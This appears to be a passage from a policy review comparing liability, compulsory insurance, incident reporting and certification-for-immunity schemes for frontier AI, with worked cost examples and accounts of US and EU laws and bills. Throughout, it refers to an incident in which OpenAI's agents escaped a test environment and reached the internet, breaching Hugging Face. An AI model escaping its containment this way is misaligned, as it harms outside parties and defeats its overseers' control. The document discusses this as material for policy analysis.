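| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover the specified catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | No pure captives |
| Likely insurer | Competing insurers, and captives for the largest developers | A mutual or a compulsory pool of insurers |

Trout expects the broad version to change little. Insurers would spread their attention over many small customers and exclude the worst risks. The largest developers would use pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive's losses fall on its parent, so it has no independent reason to challenge the parent's view of the danger.

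Under the narrow version, he expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6–10% of the limit each year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million limit. He bases this estimate on conversations with insurers, not on a record of claims. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and technology companies' cover for professional errors costs 0.3–3%. Since insurers often aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims, a rate of 6–10% would imply one total loss about every 17 to 42 years. Part of the price probably reflects insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

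Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million, so nobody knows the market price of the $2 billion policy he wants. At the same rate, it would cost $120–200 million a year. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they don't, would threaten to make insurers join a pool, known as a joint underwriting association. American nuclear operators use both arrangements. Trout thinks a mutual would charge less and do more to prevent accidents.

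Even a $2 billion limit may be too low for the premium to lead a developer to take a precaution. With that limit, precaution A would cut the premium from $40 million to $20 million for the developer that believes its 2% risk is only 0.2%. The developer also expects A to save it $8 million in damages above the limit, but it won't spend $50 million to save $28 million. In this example, the limit would have to be about $4.4 billion before the lower premium led the developer to buy A. The insurer could make A a condition of cover, but it would struggle to insist that a customer spend $50 million to save the insurer $20 million if the customer could go to a competitor.

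A mutual with four or five members would also be an odd regulator, because the companies it checks would own it. Trout answers that no single developer would control the board, and that members would put pressure on each other because they share the losses. That pressure should restrain one reckless member, but it seems less likely to stop a risky practice that all of them find profitable. He also concedes that pooling does little to spread such rare and enormous losses. He wants the mutual mainly for its modelling, monitoring and safeguards.

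### Weil's version

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil proposes replacing independent verification organisations (IVOs) with compulsory insurance. Under the leading IVO proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so lenient organisations would get more business. An insurer could hire the same experts, but it would lose money if they passed an unsafe developer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and neither task requires officials to judge whether a model is safe.

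Weil proposes that insurers base premiums on what they can observe before an accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer has released the model. They would charge more when a system is hard to assess, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine it. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those it had assessed. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar when they adjust an employer's premium to its actual payroll at the end of the year.

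Weil thinks the system is working as intended if the premium forces a company to slow down or change direction. That is true only if the premium is roughly right. A surcharge for uncertainty could also stop a safe project that insurers don't understand.

Weil is more cautious than Trout about catastrophes. An insurer has limited capital, so it could not pay for the very largest losses and would have little reason to include them in the premium. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He uses the term "insurable layer" for the harms that private capital can cover. Trout's $2 billion policy fits within that layer, so the two proposals are closer than they appear.

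Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable accidents reduce the extreme risks too. Weakened safeguards and poor containment, the failures behind the Hugging Face breach, could contribute to much worse events. This is plausible for containment, but some dangers produce few small claims for insurers to learn from. For example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon might cause no insured losses before an enormous one.

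### Why insurance needs liability

Weil and Arnold warn that even compulsory insurance probably won't work without liability. If gaps in the law, legal immunities or weak enforcement let developers avoid paying for harm, their insurers avoid paying too, and premiums no longer reflect the danger.

After the Hugging Face breach, the company decided not to sue OpenAI, so a policy covering OpenAI's liability to others might have paid nothing. A sensible insurer would still have raised the premium, since the next victim might sue. But if victims rarely sued, even a careful insurer would have little reason to demand better containment.

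A legislature could still put insurance first by focusing on the insurance requirement and relying on existing negligence law, or it could pass strict liability and compulsory insurance together.

### Copying, lawsuits and the critics' other objections

In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American scholars of insurance law, argued that enthusiasts exaggerate how much insurers reduce harm. In their view, most of what insurers do merely limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. They regard a deductible, for example, as an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour. His main answer is the first step of his test, which is to look for companies that were taking too little care before they bought insurance.

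Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers will invest much in safety, because rivals can copy the results. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million developing a containment test that cuts a customer's expected claims from $40 million to $30 million a year. A rival can adopt the test, base its quote on the lower figure and take the customer without spending anything on research. The customer might also decide it is now safe enough to go without insurance.

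Compulsory insurance removes the last possibility. Trout would deal with the copying by having a single insurer, which could keep the benefit of its research. He cites a study of public monopolies that insure Swiss homes as evidence that monopolies invest more in preventing losses. But a monopoly also removes the competition that Ben-Shahar, Logue and Weil rely on to keep premiums accurate. A developer that was charged too much would have no other insurer to go to. A mutual reduces this problem by returning surplus premiums to its members, but they still couldn't switch if it set unreasonable conditions.

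Trout raises another problem with a monopoly insurer. Courts deciding negligence cases often compare a company with the rest of its industry. If the insurer funded research that raised industry standards, customers that were slow to meet them could face more claims. The insurer might do better by keeping standards low for everyone. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

Liability insurers can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Such a lawyer might want to keep private a document like OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which describes the warnings in May and June.

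Trout thinks this is a serious danger and would counter it with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court, and with laws that force companies to disclose accidents. He says similar disclosure laws have led cyber insurers and their customers to focus more on reducing harm. Both remedies are sensible, but they mean compulsory insurance works best after legislators have dealt with liability and reporting.

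Avraham and Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), arguing that insurers can profit from greater danger because it increases demand for their products. For instance, insurers that pay ransoms help to fund further hacking. The objection is weaker for compulsory insurance, because demand would not disappear if AI became safer. Premiums would still fall, however, so an insurer owned by outside investors might not welcome a very large improvement in safety. The owners of a mutual insurer would welcome it, because they pay the premiums.

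If private regulation works well, governments may also see less reason to develop their own expertise. Trout says this concern needs a fuller analysis than he gives it, but he thinks private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers can try out a precaution before a government makes it compulsory, and private regulators tend to be stricter when they expect the government to intervene if they fail. The threat of intervention is credible only if officials know enough about AI to recognise a failure and write rules themselves.

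## The case for safety standards and incident reporting first

People who would start with standards or reporting mostly accept that the threat of paying damages makes companies more careful, but they doubt that it is enough to prevent the AI accidents they fear most. They want governments to control what developers do, or at least find out about it, before those accidents happen.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, is the classic account of when liability or regulation works better. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

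### Shavell's four determinants

Developers know their own models better than officials do, which usually favours liability and is Weil's main reason for preferring it. But developers don't always act on what they know. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and testing continued. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as how close a terrorist group is to making a biological weapon. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) showed that a regulator with better information of this kind can correct companies that underestimate the danger.

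Ability to pay favours regulation when the harm is very large, because a safety rule still binds a developer that couldn't pay the damages.

The low chance of a lawsuit also favours regulation. Shavell had in mind harms that are hard to trace, or that are spread across so many people that nobody loses enough to sue. Many AI harms fit that description, and even a victim that knows the source may not sue, as Hugging Face's decision shows.

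Lower administrative cost is usually an advantage of liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. Shavell (2012) makes this argument formally. The advantage seems small for frontier AI, since there are only a few companies to inspect. Lawsuits are also expensive, and in an encyclopedia article, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

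Two of the four therefore count against relying on liability for the largest and least traceable AI harms, and neither of the others strongly favours it. Liability looks much better for a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice. Shavell similarly thought that serious health or environmental hazards in other industries needed direct controls.

His 1983 model shows how the pieces fit together. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes minimises x + p(x)L, as described earlier. Shavell adds q, the chance that someone sues, and y, the value of the company's assets:

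x + p(x) × q × min(L, y)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Precaution A costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which saves a fully liable developer an expected $100 million a year. If there is only a 40% chance of a lawsuit, the expected saving falls to $40 million, less than A costs, so the developer leaves it out. A regulator that requires A doesn't have to worry about q or y.

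The regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it has to write one rule for all of them. Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage at one developer and $18 billion at another, an average of $10 billion. Precaution A costs $50 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Precaution B costs a further $80 million and cuts it from 1% to 0.5%. The best single rule requires A but not B, because on average A prevents $100 million of expected harm and B prevents only $50 million. The safer developer then spends $50 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. The more dangerous one should also buy B, which would prevent $90 million of expected harm there, but the rule doesn't require it.

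Now suppose both developers can pay in full and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit. B saves the more dangerous developer $81 million, so that developer would buy both precautions without any rule, and the regulator could stop requiring A of the safer one. Shavell proves more generally that when liability works only partly, combining it with regulation is better than using either alone, and the required standard can usually be lower than under regulation alone. Adding liability to regulation achieves nothing when liability is very weak, and regulation is unnecessary when liability works perfectly.

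So the model mostly supports using both liability and safety standards, and it doesn't address timing. Using it to argue for standards first requires two more claims, that q and y are low for the worst AI harms and that those harms could arrive before courts have made liability credible. The second claim is harder to defend because nobody knows how soon that might be.

### Required precautions or required reports

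People who want to start with regulation disagree about what to require. Some want binding safety requirements that developers must meet before deploying a model, or even before training one. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. No legislature has enacted his plan.

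A binding rule can settle questions that companies otherwise answer under pressure, such as when to stop a test like OpenAI's.

Written standards also make negligence law easier to apply. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge companies by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat owner fell short of reasonable care by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, think a court could also use a voluntary document, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, to judge what is reasonable. If so, some standards already influence liability before any legislature makes them compulsory.

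Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, would start with reporting and transparency. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that there is little agreement on how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so insurers don't know which safeguards to demand from their customers. They admit that regulators have much the same problem, so their argument also counts against writing detailed safety rules now. But regulators can make companies disclose what went wrong and which safeguards they had in place. Over time, insurers and governments could use those records to find out what works.

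Schwarcz and Wolff base this argument on cyber insurance, which a later section covers. For decades most companies had no duty to report most kinds of cyberattack, and insurers never collected enough data to fill the gap. Schwarcz and Wolff think American regulators could have required reports twenty years earlier if they had not left the job to the private sector. The two make an exception for harms that everyone can see, such as self-driving car crashes, which insurers can count without a new law.

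The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both positions. Binding rules tied to a model's release would not have covered it, whereas a duty to report escapes during testing could have exposed the problem in May. But a reporting duty would not by itself stop a test, and some precautions, such as running hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet, don't need more data from a national database. Waiting for evidence makes more sense for safeguards whose effect is uncertain, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

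### A national incident database

The most detailed reporting proposal is in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper recommends an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. The database would have a voluntary track for routine mistakes, which companies will share if doing so is safe, and a mandatory track for severe ones, which they may otherwise hide.

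The voluntary track copies a reporting program in American aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of near misses on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and people who file get some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year that no regulator would otherwise see. NIST could offer AI companies a similar bargain without waiting for a new law.

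The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would probably need an act of Congress. The act would define which incidents companies must report and how quickly. It would also protect the reports from freedom of information requests and from discovery, the process of obtaining the other side's documents in a lawsuit.

CSIS recommends three further steps: a working group on the AI exclusions that insurers are adding to their policies, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). CSIS puts the database first because it is the cheapest of the four steps and the others depend on it. Without knowing which AI failures cause losses, for example, the working group can't judge whether an exclusion is too broad, and Congress can't sensibly set the size of a backstop.

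That argument supports putting reporting ahead of other insurance reforms, but not ahead of liability, which CSIS treats as already in place through ordinary lawsuits. Still, the proposal has unusually wide support. CSIS cites a July 2026 report on AI insurance that recommended a voluntary database at NIST. Its 37 co-authors came from insurers, brokers, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a public registry for the EU.

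CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than security flaws. An attacker learns nothing useful from a report that a model invented a medical billing code. Disclosure is similarly safe for most everyday errors, but not for the frontier AI incidents that matter most. A full account of how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment could help someone repeat it, so such reports would need tighter protection.

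Protecting incident reports from discovery would also prevent victims from using them to prove negligence. Legislators could reduce this problem by shielding the report itself but leaving the underlying logs open to the court. Companies would then have less reason to hide an incident, and a victim in Hugging Face's position could still find out what happened.

An incident database would also take a long time to measure the worst risks directly. If each of five frontier developers had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected wait for the first would be about 20 years. To be useful sooner, the database would have to include near misses, and analysts would have to judge which of them could have led to something much worse.

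### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have mostly chosen transparency and reporting. California first considered SB 1047, a bill more focused on liability, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described as "more focused on transparency". The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

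Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Victims could still sue for their losses. But a developer might well expect the bad publicity and lawsuits from reporting an incident to cost more than $1 million, and decide not to report it. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify on that ground.

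New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which sets the same reporting deadline.

In Congress, the main bill is the FRONTIER Act (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said it was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer:

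| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and report on risks from internal use |
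| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Also hire an IVO to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear whether it would have covered the warnings in May and June, because the bill doesn't define loss of control and staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have thought they needed to report it. The public could also send in reports, so Hugging Face could have told the government itself.

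Failing to report an incident would cost up to $1 million a day. A developer that hid one for 100 days would risk a fine of up to $100 million, which is much harder to ignore than California's limit.

The bill also contains one strong binding power, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it.

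In return for these duties, developers would get a single national standard. States could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. The effect on the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is less clear, because that bill applies only to AI and requires developers to keep safety records.

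Congress does not seem to have passed the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached a full House vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described little consensus and a president opposed to regulation. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

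### The European Union's attempt

The EU went furthest in trying to set standards before liability rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive and a revision of the Product Liability Directive, an older law on defective goods.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It treats AI systems as high-risk if their intended use could threaten people's health, safety or rights, as in hiring, education or essential services. Separate rules cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the developers of those models have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

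The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

The AI Liability Directive was meant to connect liability to the duties in the AI Act. A claimant would still have had to show fault, but a breach of certain duties in the Act could have established it. A court could then have presumed, in some circumstances, that the fault caused the AI system to behave as it did. It could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission gave up on the proposal in early 2025, saying it expected no agreement.

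The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on sale after that date. Injured people have to prove a defect, but a court will presume one if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm they suffered. The court will also presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose.

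The delay has therefore reversed the planned order for high-risk systems, although standards came first for the largest general-purpose models. Suppose that in spring 2027 a new AI system for sorting emergency calls wrongly gives someone a low priority, and they are injured as a result. They could sue under the new directive, but they couldn't use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules to show that the system was defective, because those rules would not yet apply.

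CSIS concludes that Europe wrote the world's most ambitious AI law but still left companies to settle much of who pays through contracts with each other. National laws fill some of the gaps, and Italy passed its own AI law in 2025. Bruegel has suggested reviving the abandoned liability rules, but CSIS sees no sign of momentum. Whether standards or liability rules come first, the other may never follow. It is too early to tell from the EU whether starting with standards makes AI safer, because the largest group of rules has not begun to apply.

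### Wrong, slow or captured

That history gives critics of early standards plenty of support. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models because it came out before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them later. The FRONTIER Act could also become outdated. It identifies frontier models by a threshold of computing power used in training, which officials could raise but not lower. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some will fall outside the law.

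Drafters can reply that they no longer try to specify each precaution. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would write their own safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements that officials would review every year. This uses developers' knowledge, but it also lets them write many of the rules they are judged by. The yearly auditor would check only whether a company had followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. For the largest developers, an IVO would also have to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This resembles Learned Hand's comparison, but it would be made before any harm occurs, and it requires the same probabilities, which nobody can yet measure well.

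Companies can also follow every safety rule and still ignore the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They propose requiring developers to document how they weighed risks, as well as whether they completed each step.

Incident reporting is probably the quickest option. NIST could open a voluntary database under its existing powers, and the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set up a channel for reports. By comparison, more than six years will pass between the Commission's proposal and the first high-risk rules, and liability is hardly faster because lawsuits take so long.

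Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, because officials depend on the leading developers for much of their expertise. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The fear is that large companies will support rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by placing the most expensive duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. It would also let state attorneys general enforce its reporting duties, so a developer that had won over federal officials could still face a fine.

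Reporting duties give the industry less to capture, because they don't favour one company's safety technique over another's. Companies could still lobby over which incidents count. California requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which already excludes most near misses, the incidents a regulator would most want to learn from.

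## The case for exchanging safety certification for protection from lawsuits

Some people think governments can combine liability and safety standards by giving developers that meet a safety standard some protection from lawsuits. The government would set the aims, and licensed private certifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would write the detailed standards and check that developers meet them. This trade depends on existing liability law, because a company that doesn't expect to be sued has no reason to want the protection.

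Dean Ball, the critic of American product liability law, set out the best-known version in April 2025, when he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Ball's proposal

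Ball is mainly concerned with harm that a developer's customers do to other people. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when somebody commits a crime using its electricity. Ball expects AI to become a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. Courts usually hold companies liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and he doubts that this would limit liability much for a technology that can help with almost anything people do.

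Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

The comparison with phone companies has a weakness. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but AI developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for signs of crime. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also notes that phone and power companies are often heavily regulated, and he offers AI developers a lighter version of the same bargain:

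1. A legislature creates a commission to license the certifiers. In a federal version, its members would include the heads of agencies such as NIST, along with outsiders whom Congress and the president appoint. The commission judges each applicant's technical ability and its independence from the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can join a certifier or stay out. If it joins, the certifier audits it once a year.
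4. As long as the developer keeps its certificate, nobody can win a tort claim against it for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The certifier can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission can also take away a certifier's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations, and then all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

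The shield wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People could still sue under civil rights, consumer protection or environmental statutes, or over a developer's own use of its models. Ball thought that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people online. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI under his scheme.

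### The bills in California, Ohio and Connecticut

California began with more protection than Ball proposed and ended with almost none. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's backing, would have given developers of certified models a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the bill would also have protected companies that used the models. If a company had noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one had killed a pedestrian, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer.

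McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence that it had not. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. No company has to hire an IVO, and the state has until January 2028 to write the rules for choosing them.

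The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a much stronger presumption. To overcome it, a victim would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of whether a claim is more likely true than not. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs. According to Fathom, certification will give companies "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and a University of Connecticut institute will advise on whether to make the pilot permanent.

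| Law, strongest protection first | What certification does in court | How a victim can still win | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as introduced | Gives a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage | Prove intentional misconduct | Legislators removed this protection |
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Creates a presumption against liability for the risks that the IVO checked | Give clear and convincing evidence that a listed kind of misconduct caused the harm | Bill in committee |
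| California SB 813, as amended in May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care | Give evidence that it did not | Legislators removed this protection |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Supports the company's case in private lawsuits | Prove the claim in the usual way | Law, with a pilot probably starting in July 2027 |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Counts as relevant evidence | Prove the claim in the usual way | Law, taking effect in January 2027 |

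Ohio's list of misconduct covers recklessness, misleading the IVO, breaking its conditions, hiding newly identified risks from it and failing to make the corrections it orders, but not ordinary carelessness. A developer that did everything its IVO asked would win even if a jury thought the IVO had asked for far too little. The presumption is therefore closer to Ball's shield than to California's amended version, and it isn't limited to misuse by customers. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and none since, so the bill may well lapse when the legislature's session ends this month.

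Connecticut's General Assembly passed two versions of its pilot in spring 2026, and its *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repealed the first. According to BABL AI, an auditing firm, the first version was due to start on 1 July 2027, and the second probably kept that date. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that the first version offered no true safe harbour and that companies couldn't use their certificates as evidence when the state took action against them.

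### Certainty, volunteers and faster standards

Under negligence law, a developer releasing a model has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable, perhaps years later. With certification, the developer would know the standard in advance. Ball thinks that without certification, the first important rules for frontier AI could come from judges and juries with no expertise, in whichever cases reach them. He fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by many months. Some developers might accept a stricter standard than a court would apply if they could know it in advance.

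Because the scheme is voluntary, a legislature could pass it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Developers who join would also have to let outsiders check their work before anyone is hurt, which ordinary liability doesn't require. In Ohio, for example, an IVO would have to set rules for when its clients must tell it about incidents and newly detected risks.

But the developers that most need checking may be the least interested in certification. The developer in the earlier example faces a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident but believes the chance is 0.2%. Suppose the accident would come from a customer's misuse, and an IVO offers full protection to any developer that buys precaution A for $50 million. This developer would stay out because it expects to owe only $20 million a year without protection. A developer that estimated the risk correctly would expect to owe $200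 million a year and would join.

Ball wants certification to compete with ordinary liability so that developers' choices show which system works better, but developers would mostly choose the system that costs them less. Someone would still have to measure which prevents more harm, as Connecticut's evaluation might try to do. Measuring this may take a long time, because few of these cases reach court. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects H.B. 628 to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

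The best argument for IVOs is probably speed. Under the Ohio bill, an IVO could change its standards as soon as it told the attorney general in writing. The attorney general would have six months to reject the change, and the IVO would have 30 days after a rejection to revise its plan. This process is far quicker than the EU's progress on its high-risk rules. Ball also expects certifiers to specialise, for instance in models with published weights, and to use AI to write tests and monitor developers. However, an IVO could use the same procedure to weaken a standard, and the weaker version could apply for months before the attorney general rejected it.

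### Floors and ceilings

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the vetoed SB 1047 as a floor, a safety standard that a developer can meet and still lose in court. It described the original SB 813 as a ceiling, a standard that ends the developer's liability once it is met.

The difference matters most when a standard requires too little. Suppose customer misuse could cause $20 billion of harm, and the standard requires precaution A but not precaution B. As in the earlier examples, A leaves a 1% yearly chance of that harm, and B would halve that chance for another $80 million. B is worth buying because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm.

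If the standard is a ceiling, the developer buys A and stops, because B would cost it $80 million and save it nothing. If the standard is a floor, a well-informed court would find the developer careless for leaving out B. The developer would expect to owe $200 million a year in damages without B, so it buys B.

A ceiling would work just as well if the certifier knew to require B, but the developer may be the only one who knows that B exists. This is why Weil prefers liability. He argues that a shield replaces the incentive to reduce risk in any worthwhile way with an incentive to do "only what earns the shield".

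The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, made a related argument against SB 813. The group said courts can already count compliance with a good standard in a developer's favour, so a shield mainly changes the result when the standard was poor. This is largely right about verdicts, but a shield could also save a developer years of legal fees by getting a case dismissed early.

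Ceilings can also discourage developers and their customers from looking for problems. The committee warned that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine its dangers, because nobody could then show that they had intended the harm. Ohio's bill partly deals with this by removing the presumption from a defendant that hides newly identified risks. But a developer could avoid losing the presumption this way by not looking for new risks, unless its IVO requires it to look.

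A floor avoids most of these problems but gives developers less reason to volunteer, as the Connecticut lobby's complaint shows. Recognising developers that exceed the minimum could encourage them to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June version of the bill with a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one, but the final act contains neither.

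Ball suggests a compromise in which the full shield covers only smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the court would either presume that the developer had taken reasonable care or give it no protection. Limits on nuclear operators' liability do the reverse, protecting operators from the largest claims. Ball's compromise would preserve developers' incentive to prevent disasters, at least up to the amount they could pay.

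### Who pays the certifier

Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputation in the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling bonds could choose which agency rated them, so agencies competing for their business were under pressure to give generous ratings. A developer could shop for a lenient IVO in the same way. The risk is greater when certification protects the developer from lawsuits. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would have a weaker version of this conflict of interest, because their audits would not give developers that protection.

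Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and they lost money if it approved something dangerous. He thinks manufacturers' payments do little damage now because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want honest tests. But an escaped AI agent could attack a company that never bought anything from the developer, so customers' demand for honest tests may not protect that company.

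Supporters mainly answer that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Under Ball's rule, all of that certifier's clients would then lose protection, which is meant to make developers avoid lenient certifiers. The threat may not be enough to deter them. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $200 million. If the chance of losing protection is 5% a year, the expected cost is only $10 million a year, so the developer still chooses the lenient certifier.

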